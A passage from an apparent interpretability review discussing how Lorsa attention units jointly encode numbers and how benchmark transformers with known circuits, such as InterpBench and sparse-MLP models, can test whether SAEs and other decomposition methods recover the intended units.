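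The first unit always writes along the same direction, so it might perform a general operation that nobody has described precisely enough, such as passing on a 2 that the calculation needs. Otherwise, it switches between jobs even though it was supposed to have only one. Comparing its effect on later layers across the four operations would help distinguish these explanations.

Units can work together as neurons do. For 36 + 62, three Lorsa units together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so an analyst who reads the units one at a time would miss that they specify 36.

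### Testing on models with known circuits

Nobody knows what the right units are in an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to contain a circuit they have chosen. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 such transformers. Most of their circuits come from simple programs, and one comes from earlier work on indirect object identification.

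The training relies on swapping activations. Suppose a program adds three numbers by first adding two of them, and we want a particular node to hold the intermediate sum. For 1 + 2 + 3, the node should hold 3. If we replace its activation with the one from 4 + 5 + 6, where it should hold 9, the model should add 9 to the original third number and output 12. Training penalises any other output. It also penalises the model if swapping the activation of a supposedly unused node changes the output, which discourages the model from using that node to compute the answer.

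Evan used this technique in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* to build models whose circuits overlap. The tasks include checking whether brackets balance, comparing the numbers of left and right brackets, and removing repeated letters. A token at the start identifies the task. Several circuits pass through the same MLP, but they don't share attention heads. Evan also changed the training to swap random groups of unused nodes, because a model could otherwise learn to keep backups that take over when only one node changes.

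These models need more work before they can test SAEs. Evan hoped that sharing an MLP would produce polysemantic neurons but didn't check whether it had, and didn't train SAEs on the models. Two tasks can share an MLP while using different neurons. If an SAE didn't find the expected features, we wouldn't know whether it had missed them or training had produced different circuits from the ones intended. Ablating the neurons one at a time on each task would be a sensible first step.

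*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides models that process ordinary language and have known units. In their MLPs, a fixed number of neurons fire at each step, so researchers know exactly which vectors make up the output and can check whether an SAE or transcoder recovers them. When a dense MLP was trained to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Researchers can use this known mixture to test whether a method separates it correctly, though the figure of 150 describes this copy and not language models in general. These tests cover only MLPs, so they don't show whether a method splits attention heads correctly.

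A method can split a model into pieces that reproduce its output exactly and still fail to separate its tasks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a theoretical model with 64 small circuits in eight groups. The circuits in each group add up to a single simple piece, so eight pieces could reproduce the whole computation, but each would do eight jobs.

A convincing result would show that the units can be separated by their effects. In a model that balances brackets and removes repeated letters, removing the units for one task should reduce performance on that task to chance and leave the other intact. Swapping a unit's activation between two inputs should change the answer as the known program predicts. The test should also include a component that performs one broad operation, such as copying, to see whether the method represents the operation as one unit or at least groups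 its pieces without being told which ones belong together.

For a real model, the three-way split that Luger and colleagues propose for the line-width head would be a particularly good test, because the head has an unexplained cut-off at 1986. A replacement that attended as strongly in 1995 as in 1776 would fit the label "years" but would not copy the head's behavior faithfully.
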